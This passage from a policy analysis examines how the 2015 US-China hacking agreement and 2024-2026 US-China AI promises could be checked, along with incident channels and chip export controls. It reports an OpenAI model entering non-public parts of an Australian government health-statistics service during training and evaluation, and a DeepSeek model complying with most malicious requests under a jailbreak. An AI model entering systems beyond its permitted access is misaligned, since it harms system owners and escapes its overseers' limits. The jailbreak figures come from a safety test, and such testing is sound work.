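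FireEye could see only the intrusions that its customers and sensors revealed. Its chart counts the networks with an intruder present each month, so a break-in that lasted a year appears twelve times. The count could therefore fall because Chinese hackers broke in less often or because victims removed them sooner. Victims were getting faster at detecting intruders. Across all FireEye's investigations, from any country, the typical intruder went unnoticed for about 200 days in 2014 and just under 150 in 2015. The counts for the last few months are probably too low, because some victims would not yet have discovered their intruders by June 2016. Neither faster detection nor this delay is likely to account for a fall of more than 90 per cent.

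### Why the hacking fell

The agreement had several rivals as an explanation, and FireEye treated it as one event among changes that had been under way for years.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement of September 2015 | Activity stayed low through the following months | The fall began more than a year earlier |
| Public exposure and the 2014 charges | The fall began soon after the charges | FireEye's 2013 exposure of an army hacking unit had brought no lasting fall by April 2014 |
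| Threat of sanctions in 2015 | Activity dropped again that summer | Hackers may only have paused for Xi's visit |
| Xi's military reorganisation and anti-corruption drive | Both reduced the scope for officers to hack for private profit | Chinese spying on Russia and other countries increased |
| Better concealment | Fewer detections could mean more careful hackers | FireEye saw no coordinated change in methods |

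After taking power in 2012, Xi punished officials who used state resources for their own ends, which in the army could include selling stolen secrets to companies. At the end of 2015 he put the army's hacking units under a new Strategic Support Force. A FireEye manager told FCW that this upheaval may have caused an "administrative lull". If so, the hacking would have fallen even without Xi's promise to Obama.

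Chinese hackers were still active in other countries, which does not fit well with a lull caused by a paralysing reorganisation. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cites several security firms that saw Chinese groups turning to Russian, Japanese and South Korean targets, including one group that had stopped attacking American energy companies to concentrate on Russian government agencies. But the agreement, the fear of sanctions or new military priorities could each have caused this shift, so the evidence weakens the reorganisation explanation but does not help decide among the others.

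FireEye's data cannot separate the effects of these pressures, because they all pushed the same way within about two years and the study has no comparison group. One could check whether Chinese hacking also fell in a country that had neither an agreement nor a sanctions threat, but FireEye reported a combined decline for the United States and 25 other countries, without monthly counts for each. It would also help to know whether commercial theft fell faster than military spying, since the agreement covered only commercial theft. That would require sorting the break-ins by purpose, which FireEye often could not do.

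Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Reuters that the exposure, the charges and the sanctions threat had all contributed. The timing suggests that American pressure mattered more than the agreement. The agreement may still have helped by letting Beijing retreat without admitting guilt, an option Kennan had advised American negotiators to leave open. In June 2016, an Obama administration official said the government was still not ready to declare China fully compliant.

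### The accusations of 2018

China made similar promises to Britain in October 2015 and jointly with the rest of the G20 that November. By 2018 the United States had concluded that China was breaking its word, though its agencies differed on how firmly to say so. In March the trade representative's report on Chinese technology policy accused China of violating the agreement. In July the State Department was still "monitoring" China's compliance and open to more talks (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

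On 20 December 2018, U.S. prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking for a group that security firms call APT10, and said the two had worked with the Ministry of State Security. The group allegedly broke into firms that run computer systems for other companies and used that access to reach clients in at least 12 countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes a campaign that lasted more than a decade, into 2018.

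Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said that the alleged hacking "violates" China's commitment. On the same day, the secretaries of state and homeland security were more cautious, saying in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* that the United States was "concerned that" the activity violated it (Pompeo and Nielsen, 2018). Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said that the hacking went against China's promises to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

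The case for a commercial motive was circumstantial. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein pointed out that many victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had targeted for growth. This overlap suggests a commercial motive, and military interest alone does not easily explain why the victims ranged from banks to mining companies. But the plan's ten industries include aerospace and shipbuilding, which any foreign intelligence service would watch. The indictment also accused the group of stealing the personal details of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which the 2015 agreement did not prohibit.

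Beijing denied the charges. *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says* (Zhou, 2018) reports that Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused Washington of "fabricating facts out of thin air". According to a Reuters report carried by The Wire, she also cited a statement by IBM that it had no evidence of a loss of sensitive data. Reuters' sources said IBM was one of the firms the hackers had entered. IBM's statement is weak evidence, because a company that stores other people's data has good reason to play down a break-in. Neither defendant has stood trial, so no court has tested the charges.

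Rosenstein said of China's hacking that the United States and its allies "know why they are doing it". They could have learned this from intercepted messages or a well-placed informant, just as the defector Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the purpose of the Soviet biological programme. A government with such evidence can be convinced by it, but may be unable to convince other countries without exposing the source. Washington announced no sanctions with the charges, which came less than three weeks after it agreed a trade truce with Beijing. The tariffs punished China partly for hacking, but they also covered forced technology transfer and other complaints, so Beijing had no clear sign of what it would gain by stopping the hacking alone.

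### When the purpose makes the breach

All this disagreement came from how the promise defined the banned act. Even if an American company found an intruder, FireEye traced the intruder to a Chinese group, and an intelligence agency linked the group to a ministry, the United States would still have to show why the ministry wanted the data to establish a breach.

FireEye's cases show how hard it was to tell commercial spying from military spying. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group gathered files on navigation software inside an American technology company and packed them up, apparently ready to copy them out. Such software could guide a missile or go into a commercial product. In spring 2016, three groups entered four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, but FireEye saw no theft. At another company, the hackers seemed to want information on American military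 projects, which the agreement did not ban them from seeking. FireEye concluded that analysts often cannot tell which kind of spying they have found without seeing how the thief uses the data.

Full checking would therefore have meant following stolen files through Chinese ministries and companies, which is far more than the Soviet Union accepted at its missile factory in Votkinsk. Beijing would have needed to see the National Security Agency's files to get the same assurance about American conduct. Even that access might not have shown whether a theft was commercial. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to steal data on American military aircraft, including Boeing's C-17 transport plane, and had hoped to sell what he obtained. In China a state-owned manufacturer may build both airliners and bombers, so the same stolen drawing can help both the air force and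 a company. The American distinction assumed that national security and business were separate, which is much less true in China, so a promise that seemed to concern only conduct also depended on how China organises its economy.

A ban on training AI for a stated purpose would have the same weakness. Suppose two governments agreed not to train models for offensive hacking. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a company repair them or an army exploit them, and much the same training produces both abilities. An observer who detected the training run would, like FireEye with the navigation files, know what someone had done but not why. The purpose could also change after training if a different ministry acquired the model.

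A ban on AI training would in one respect be harder to police than the hacking agreement. Hackers have to enter the victim's network, where the victim can look for them, but a training run takes place in the rival's own data centre. A ban on uses of AI that do damage abroad, such as attacks on a foreign power grid, would be easier to check, though the victim would have to show that AI had caused the damage.

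In 2015, Washington and Beijing could have written a rule that was easier to check by putting certain targets, such as drug companies, off limits whatever the motive. Any proven government intrusion into those targets would then have been a breach. But American agencies would also have had to stop spying on those companies, including foreign ones they suspected of helping to make chemical weapons. Limits on the amount of computation used in AI training are similarly crude.

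## What American and Chinese leaders promised on AI, 2024 to 2026

The 2015 hacking agreement at least defined the theft it banned. American and Chinese leaders have made looser promises about AI since 2024, and the two governments have not signed a joint text that sets them out. Each side publishes its own account of a meeting, and sometimes only one side reports a promise.

### Geneva and Lima

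Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article, suggests that Beijing saw such talks mostly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

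After the talks, the White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its officials had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, which mainly meant export controls on advanced chips. The governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls the results of the talks modest.

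In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to both governments, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to match it, so China changed its position more than the United States did.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though people often describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. AI could still sort satellite warnings, draft target lists or estimate how many minutes a president has left to respond. If it supplied everything a leader knew, it would have a good deal of influence over the leader's decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic and would rather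 the two governments agree on red lines and methods of risk assessment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

Xi made a promise about the use of nuclear weapons in Lima, but at the same meeting he told Biden that China had four red lines, one of which was its political "path and system".

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

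The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for more than two years. In May 2026 President Donald Trump visited Beijing, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and chief trade negotiator with China, called future talks on "AI protocols" one of the trip's three most important achievements. He said they would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, and did not mention non-state actors.

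Part of Bessent's aim would be easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights. The theft or quiet sale of weights would be far harder for outsiders to detect. A strict rule against publication would fall much more heavily on China, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights while the leading American companies mostly sell access. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai warned at the time that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse for treating open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters.

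Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began four months later. On 20 September he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade negotiations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry later said that He and Bessent would lead an AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and had already held its first session. The same officials therefore handle both tariffs and AI. This gives AI a regular place on senior officials' agenda, but it also makes it easier for either side to link AI safety to a dispute about soybeans or rare earths.

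Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published nearly matching statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers, and said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, but China's statement the next day still called it AI. Although the name itself matters little, the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one side reports something more important.

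Neither government promised to slow down, test or disclose anything. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American work to China while he thought America was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi, by contrast, talked about keeping AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

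Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a modest request about internal governance. China's public summary did not include it, but Chinese experts had suggested something similar in May. Cai listed model evaluation among the subjects for exchange, on condition that China was not "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that Washington had defined alone. As she puts it, Beijing objects more to one-sided supervision than to discussing model evaluation.

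### Two versions of the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention military AI. The same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

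The military promise became public a day later, when Bessent described it on American television. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions. In the first, the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the second, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but a general could satisfy the second by ordering an invasion and leaving every later decision to machines.

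No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent described but does not confirm it. When a reporter asked Trump what minimal safeguards would mean, he answered that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech site iDNES.cz.

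| Meeting | Both governments reported | One side alone reported | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risks | Each side's complaints | Any next step |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | | AI's role in warning, planning and advice |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A future dialogue | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent) | Which models and which actors |
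| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Agreement to say "super intelligence" (White House) | What counts as an incident, who answers, what happens next |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | Humans in military decisions (Bessent) | What is "major", and how much a human must do |

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. In early December it was still unclear whether the session had taken place or what it had produced. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, said on 3 December that he wanted the Miami meeting to end the year well and 2027 to be a year of implementation. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* reported that he named four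 priorities: meetings between the leaders, trade and law enforcement, Taiwan, and global governance. AI was not one of them, though it could come under global governance. He also repeated the four red lines from Lima.

### Why outsiders cannot check who gives the order

A promise that a human will decide is a promise about behaviour, since a human either makes the decision or does not. But the decision happens inside a chain of command, which is among the parts of a state that foreigners see least.

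In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union brought into service a system called Perimeter, meant to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leaders had failed, a crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. American satellites had counted Soviet silos for more than a decade, but they could not show who was able to fire the missiles. The outside world learned how Perimeter worked only in the 1990s, largely from people who had worked on the Soviet systems.

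Three kinds of evidence could make a promise of human control more believable:

- **Doctrine.** Each government could publish its rules on which decisions belong to people and at what rank. An officer who wanted to automate one of them would then have to break a known rule.
- **Exercises.** Foreign observers, like those the Soviet Union agreed to admit to its military exercises in 1986, could watch whether units wait for a person's order before they act.
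- **Exchanges between officers.** Specialists could explain to each other what their software shows a commander and how long the commander usually has. Vague or inconsistent answers would be informative.

None of this would prove compliance. A government can keep a second set of rules secret, stage an exercise for visitors, and change the software the following week. Even complete access might not show whether a government had complied, because an officer who approves each recommendation within seconds is "involved" in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. He added that the Chinese military has looked to AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. The American military also wants to use AI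 this way.

Deeper access would also bring the worst form of the trade-off between transparency and security, because an observer who learned exactly how a firing order travels would also learn where to interrupt it.

How much evidence a promise needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a promise holds without any detection if the gain from successful cheating is small enough. The Lima promise may be close to that case. A leader who let a machine decide on nuclear war might save a few minutes but would give up the most important power of the office, and Xi, who has spent years tightening the party's control of the army, has little reason to want that. Conventional war is different, because a force that lets machines choose targets could beat one that waits for people. The Shenzhen understanding has the weakest text, although in Bessent's broader version it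 covers the decisions where the temptation to cheat is strongest.

### What an incident channel adds

The channel agreed in September differs from the promises of human control because each country can sometimes check whether the other is using it. If people in one country notice something an AI system in the other has done, they can see whether a warning arrived.

The Chernobyl accident shows how such a test works. A Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow told no other government. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive particles that had not come from their own reactor, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Within months, states had negotiated a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents with cross-border effects. Other states can detect a breach of that rule without inspecting a reactor, because wind carries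 radioactive particles across borders.

AI incidents can cross borders. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for medical statistics in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is an American ally, but Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and found it unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

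A phone call alone would give little assurance, because a real attacker would also call the intrusion an accident. A useful notice could list the addresses the system used, the times it was active and the commands it ran, and the victim could compare these with its own records. That would not settle intent, the question on which the hacking agreement failed, but it would give the victim what it needs to shut the intruder out, and real attackers would seldom provide that.

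With enough cases, comparing the two sides' lists would also give a rough measure of honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one year China reports 21 incidents and the United States detects 10 on its own, 7 of which are on China's list. China has then reported 70 per cent of the incidents the United States detected. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, there were about $21/0.7 = 30$, and 9 went unreported. But a government that wanted to look honest would report the incidents it expected the other side to discover and omit the rest, so the true number would be higher. The comparison would also miss accidents that stay inside one laboratory, because they would leave no evidence abroad.

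All this requires a definition of an incident, and in mid-November neither government had published one. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. EconoTimes found no public information about the staff, the threshold for an alert or what either side should do after receiving one. Without a threshold, a government that fails to report an event can say it judged the event too minor.

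A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war is a better-drafted model. Each country agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of war. A duty officer could tell fairly easily whether either clause applied.

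### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The closest precedent for managing dangerous encounters without limiting either side's forces is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies concluded in May 1972 at the Moscow summit that also produced SALT I. Their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier.

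The agreement required ships to follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions, stay clear of the other side's formations, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Each navy had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of dangerous activities on the high seas, such as missile firings. Complaints went through naval attachés rather than ambassadors, and officers from both navies met every year to review them.

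The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked fairly well. Serious incidents became rarer, and officers from the two navies kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had stopped most other contact. Deliberate confrontations still happened, and in 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Two features explain much of the agreement's success. Every incident had witnesses on both sides, so nobody needed inspectors to establish that a collision had happened. Both navies also sailed the same oceans, so each had captains at risk from the other's recklessness.

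The second condition has been missing between the United States and China. The two defence ministries signed similar rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Beijing replied that the real provocation was American surveillance flights near its coast. China had few aircraft off California that could be intercepted in the same way, so the rules mostly protected the United States. China has also refused to use a channel when it was angry. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

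AI incidents are likely to affect the two countries more evenly. Both have companies that release agents onto the same internet, and power grids and hospitals that a stray agent could enter. Unlike a collision at sea, however, an AI incident may have no second witness. The September summit also produced a commitment to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. That memorandum would suit the Shenzhen understanding better than a dialogue led by trade officials.

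### Whether a promise without checks is worth having

Supporters of unverified promises can point to the Helsinki accords, which dissidents and later reformers could quote at their own government. A Chinese or American officer who opposes automating part of the nuclear command system can now quote their own president. Talks also introduce people to each other, as the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988 did, and these contacts are useful later if the politics improve. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and wants narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and shared terminology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, does not expect an arms control treaty in the foreseeable future.

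The opposite worry is that a government may believe a promise, or find it convenient to believe it, and relax its own precautions while the other side continues the banned work, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. Talks can also replace action. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University as saying after Shenzhen that Xi had achieved his goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The charge also applies to Trump, who praised joint safeguards the next day and then said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

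The harm from a false assurance depends on what a government gives up because of it, and so far neither the United States nor China has given up anything. A new American restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The promises have therefore been fairly safe. They would become dangerous if, for example, a commander kept fewer people on watch because Bessent had said on television that the other side's machines could not start an attack on their own.

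## Chip export controls and bargaining from a lead

The chip rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit was the latest in a series that the United States began in October 2022. Export controls are the main US means of containing China in AI. They bar companies from supplying what Chinese laboratories need and require no promise from Beijing about its conduct or laws, so Washington has to watch exporters, data centres and smugglers instead of the Chinese government.

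### From shipped chips to rented ones

A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China either AI chips above a set performance level or the advanced machines that make them. The rules also cover foreign chips that depend on American technology, so they apply to the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's AI chips.

Sellers soon found gaps in the controls. The 2022 BIS rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS switched to a measure of how much computing a chip does for its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also restricted more chipmaking equipment and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop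 resale.

The Biden administration's last major chip export rule, issued in January 2025, applied worldwide. It set a general licence requirement for advanced chips, exempted 18 allies and imposed caps on many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, it warned companies that using AI chips from Huawei, China's leading maker, "risks violating" American regulations, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports.

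Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to data centres that sold computing to China.

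The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days, 750 H100s would perform about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power abroad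 to train small models, but far too little to train a frontier model.

The rule also covers chips already installed. A foreign data centre needs permission if it starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, and those that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier said the opposite and had backed a bill in Congress to give it this power, so the rule may be challenged in court. A Malaysian operator who relied on the earlier advice has also learned that American assurances about chips can change retroactively, and Beijing will remember this if Washington ever offers to relax the controls.

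### Estimates of China's lag

Chinese models are closer to the American frontier than the difference in chips would suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that they have trailed by about seven months on average, but suggests adding two months because American companies often hold back their best models for months before release. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months.

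The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The think tank IFP, whose work ChinaTalk summarises, used the past relation between compute and capability to estimate that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, lets the Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap.

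The estimate implies that the lead grows slowly as the chip gap widens. A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. Halving China's compute again would add only one such step, while ending distillation would add about six and a half months, as much as quadrupling the chip gap. A lead of 24 months would need a ratio of about 170 to 1. This arithmetic would no longer hold if AI takes over much of AI research, because a laboratory with more compute would then also improve its methods faster.

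Distillation is mainly a matter for the companies whose models are copied. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation in September 2026, and that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects them to find ways around this.

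The lag does not prove that the controls caused it, since American companies were ahead before 2022 and have far more money. Better evidence is that Chinese executives say a shortage of compute holds them back, and that buyers have taken large risks to get American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The controls probably slow Chinese companies, but they have not yet produced a lead measured in years.

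### The argument for leading first

At first American officials worried about anyone misusing advanced AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of export controls, argues that this worry narrowed around 2022 to China as an "authoritarian" power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) defends that focus. It argues that AI could remove a limit on authoritarian rule, which has always depended on people to watch, censor and arrest other people. It also expects armies to field a new model's abilities within weeks, giving a military advantage to whichever government controls the leading laboratories. It concludes that the United States and its allies should stay ahead, by 12 to 24 months if possible.

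Anthropic also argues that when rival laboratories are about equally advanced, each is tempted to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This would apply to any two rivals. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

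These figures concern laboratory practice, the least demanding level of internal governance. DeepSeek could improve its safeguards without a change in who rules China, and because it publishes its weights, anyone could download its next model and repeat the test. The figures therefore support asking Chinese laboratories for better practice at least as much as they support withholding chips from them. Only the argument about repression and military power depends on China's political system.

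In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), built these ideas into a three-step plan for slowing AI progress. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei added that the steps need not come strictly in that order. The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by the policy specialist Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express.

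According to the summary of the essay in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. In this plan, export controls keep that lead from shrinking. In November, Amodei described the last step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

ChinaTalk gives a reason to think the budget is larger than that. Chinese laboratories gain from following closely, because they can distil American models, copy methods that already work and buy older training data cheaply. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material, and the gap might hardly change. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also predicts that a domestic slowdown would slow China. On this view, the United States could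 begin regulating its own laboratories without a wider lead or Beijing's agreement. Export controls would still matter, since the 13-month estimate assumes the present difference in compute, but widening the lead would be much less urgent.

### Managing China or defeating it

In "Competition Without Catastrophe" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019), Kurt Campbell, who had criticised engagement in 2018, and Jake Sullivan, later Biden's national security adviser, proposed a limited rivalry with China. They thought engagement had wrongly assumed it could transform China, and warned that competition might repeat the mistake by expecting China to give in or collapse. They argued that the United States should instead live with the existing Chinese government, on terms that favour American interests. They rejected Cold War containment because it rested on Kennan's prediction that the Soviet Union would change.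 But their policy would still limit China's power to influence its conduct, which is containment in the sense used here.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican who had led the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave the opposite advice in the same magazine in 2024. In "No Substitute for Victory" they argued that the United States should win the rivalry rather than manage it. Victory, in their view, would mean that China's rulers gave up trying to prevail over America and its friends, and that Chinese people looked for a form of government that did not depend on repression.

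Campbell and Sullivan think an AI agreement with China's present government is worth having if its terms are good. They advised Washington to compete first, then offer cooperation on shared dangers without making concessions elsewhere to get it. The Biden administration broadly did this when it restricted chip exports from 2022 and sent officials to Geneva to discuss AI risks in 2024. The policy allows promises about conduct, like the one on nuclear weapons at Lima, but it rules out trading the controls for safety.

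An agreement is worth much less if the aim is a different kind of government in China, as it is for Pottinger and Gallagher. A promise from the present government would gain time at best, and easing export controls would strengthen the rulers the policy is meant to defeat. Beijing would also have reason to see any inspector as a step towards its removal, as Saddam Hussein did. A change of government could take decades, as it did in the Soviet Union, while estimates put America's lead in AI at about six to nine months.

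Anthropic's position lies between targeting behaviour and targeting internal governance. The company does not call for a change of government in China, and it supports safety talks with Chinese experts. Like Kennan, it traces the main danger to the regime, but the measures it recommends limit the regime's capabilities. It does not say what Beijing could do to have the controls lifted, and if the political system is the danger, good conduct by Chinese laboratories would not be enough.

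### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials took Amodei's September essay as a statement of American policy. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

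Parts of this reply are weak. Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy", so the essay hardly represented Washington's position. Xiao is right that Anthropic has a commercial interest, but that does not make the company wrong about chips. China also uses its own control of vital supplies. In October 2025 it announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that factories need for magnets and electronics, and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with them. Beijing did not offer to limit its own laboratories in return for the slowdown it said it wanted to discuss.

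Later events strengthened Xiang's complaint, whatever Amodei had intended. He had asked Washington both to support a slowdown and to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Two months later the Trump administration adopted the restriction on rentals, while the United States still had no law that slowed American laboratories.

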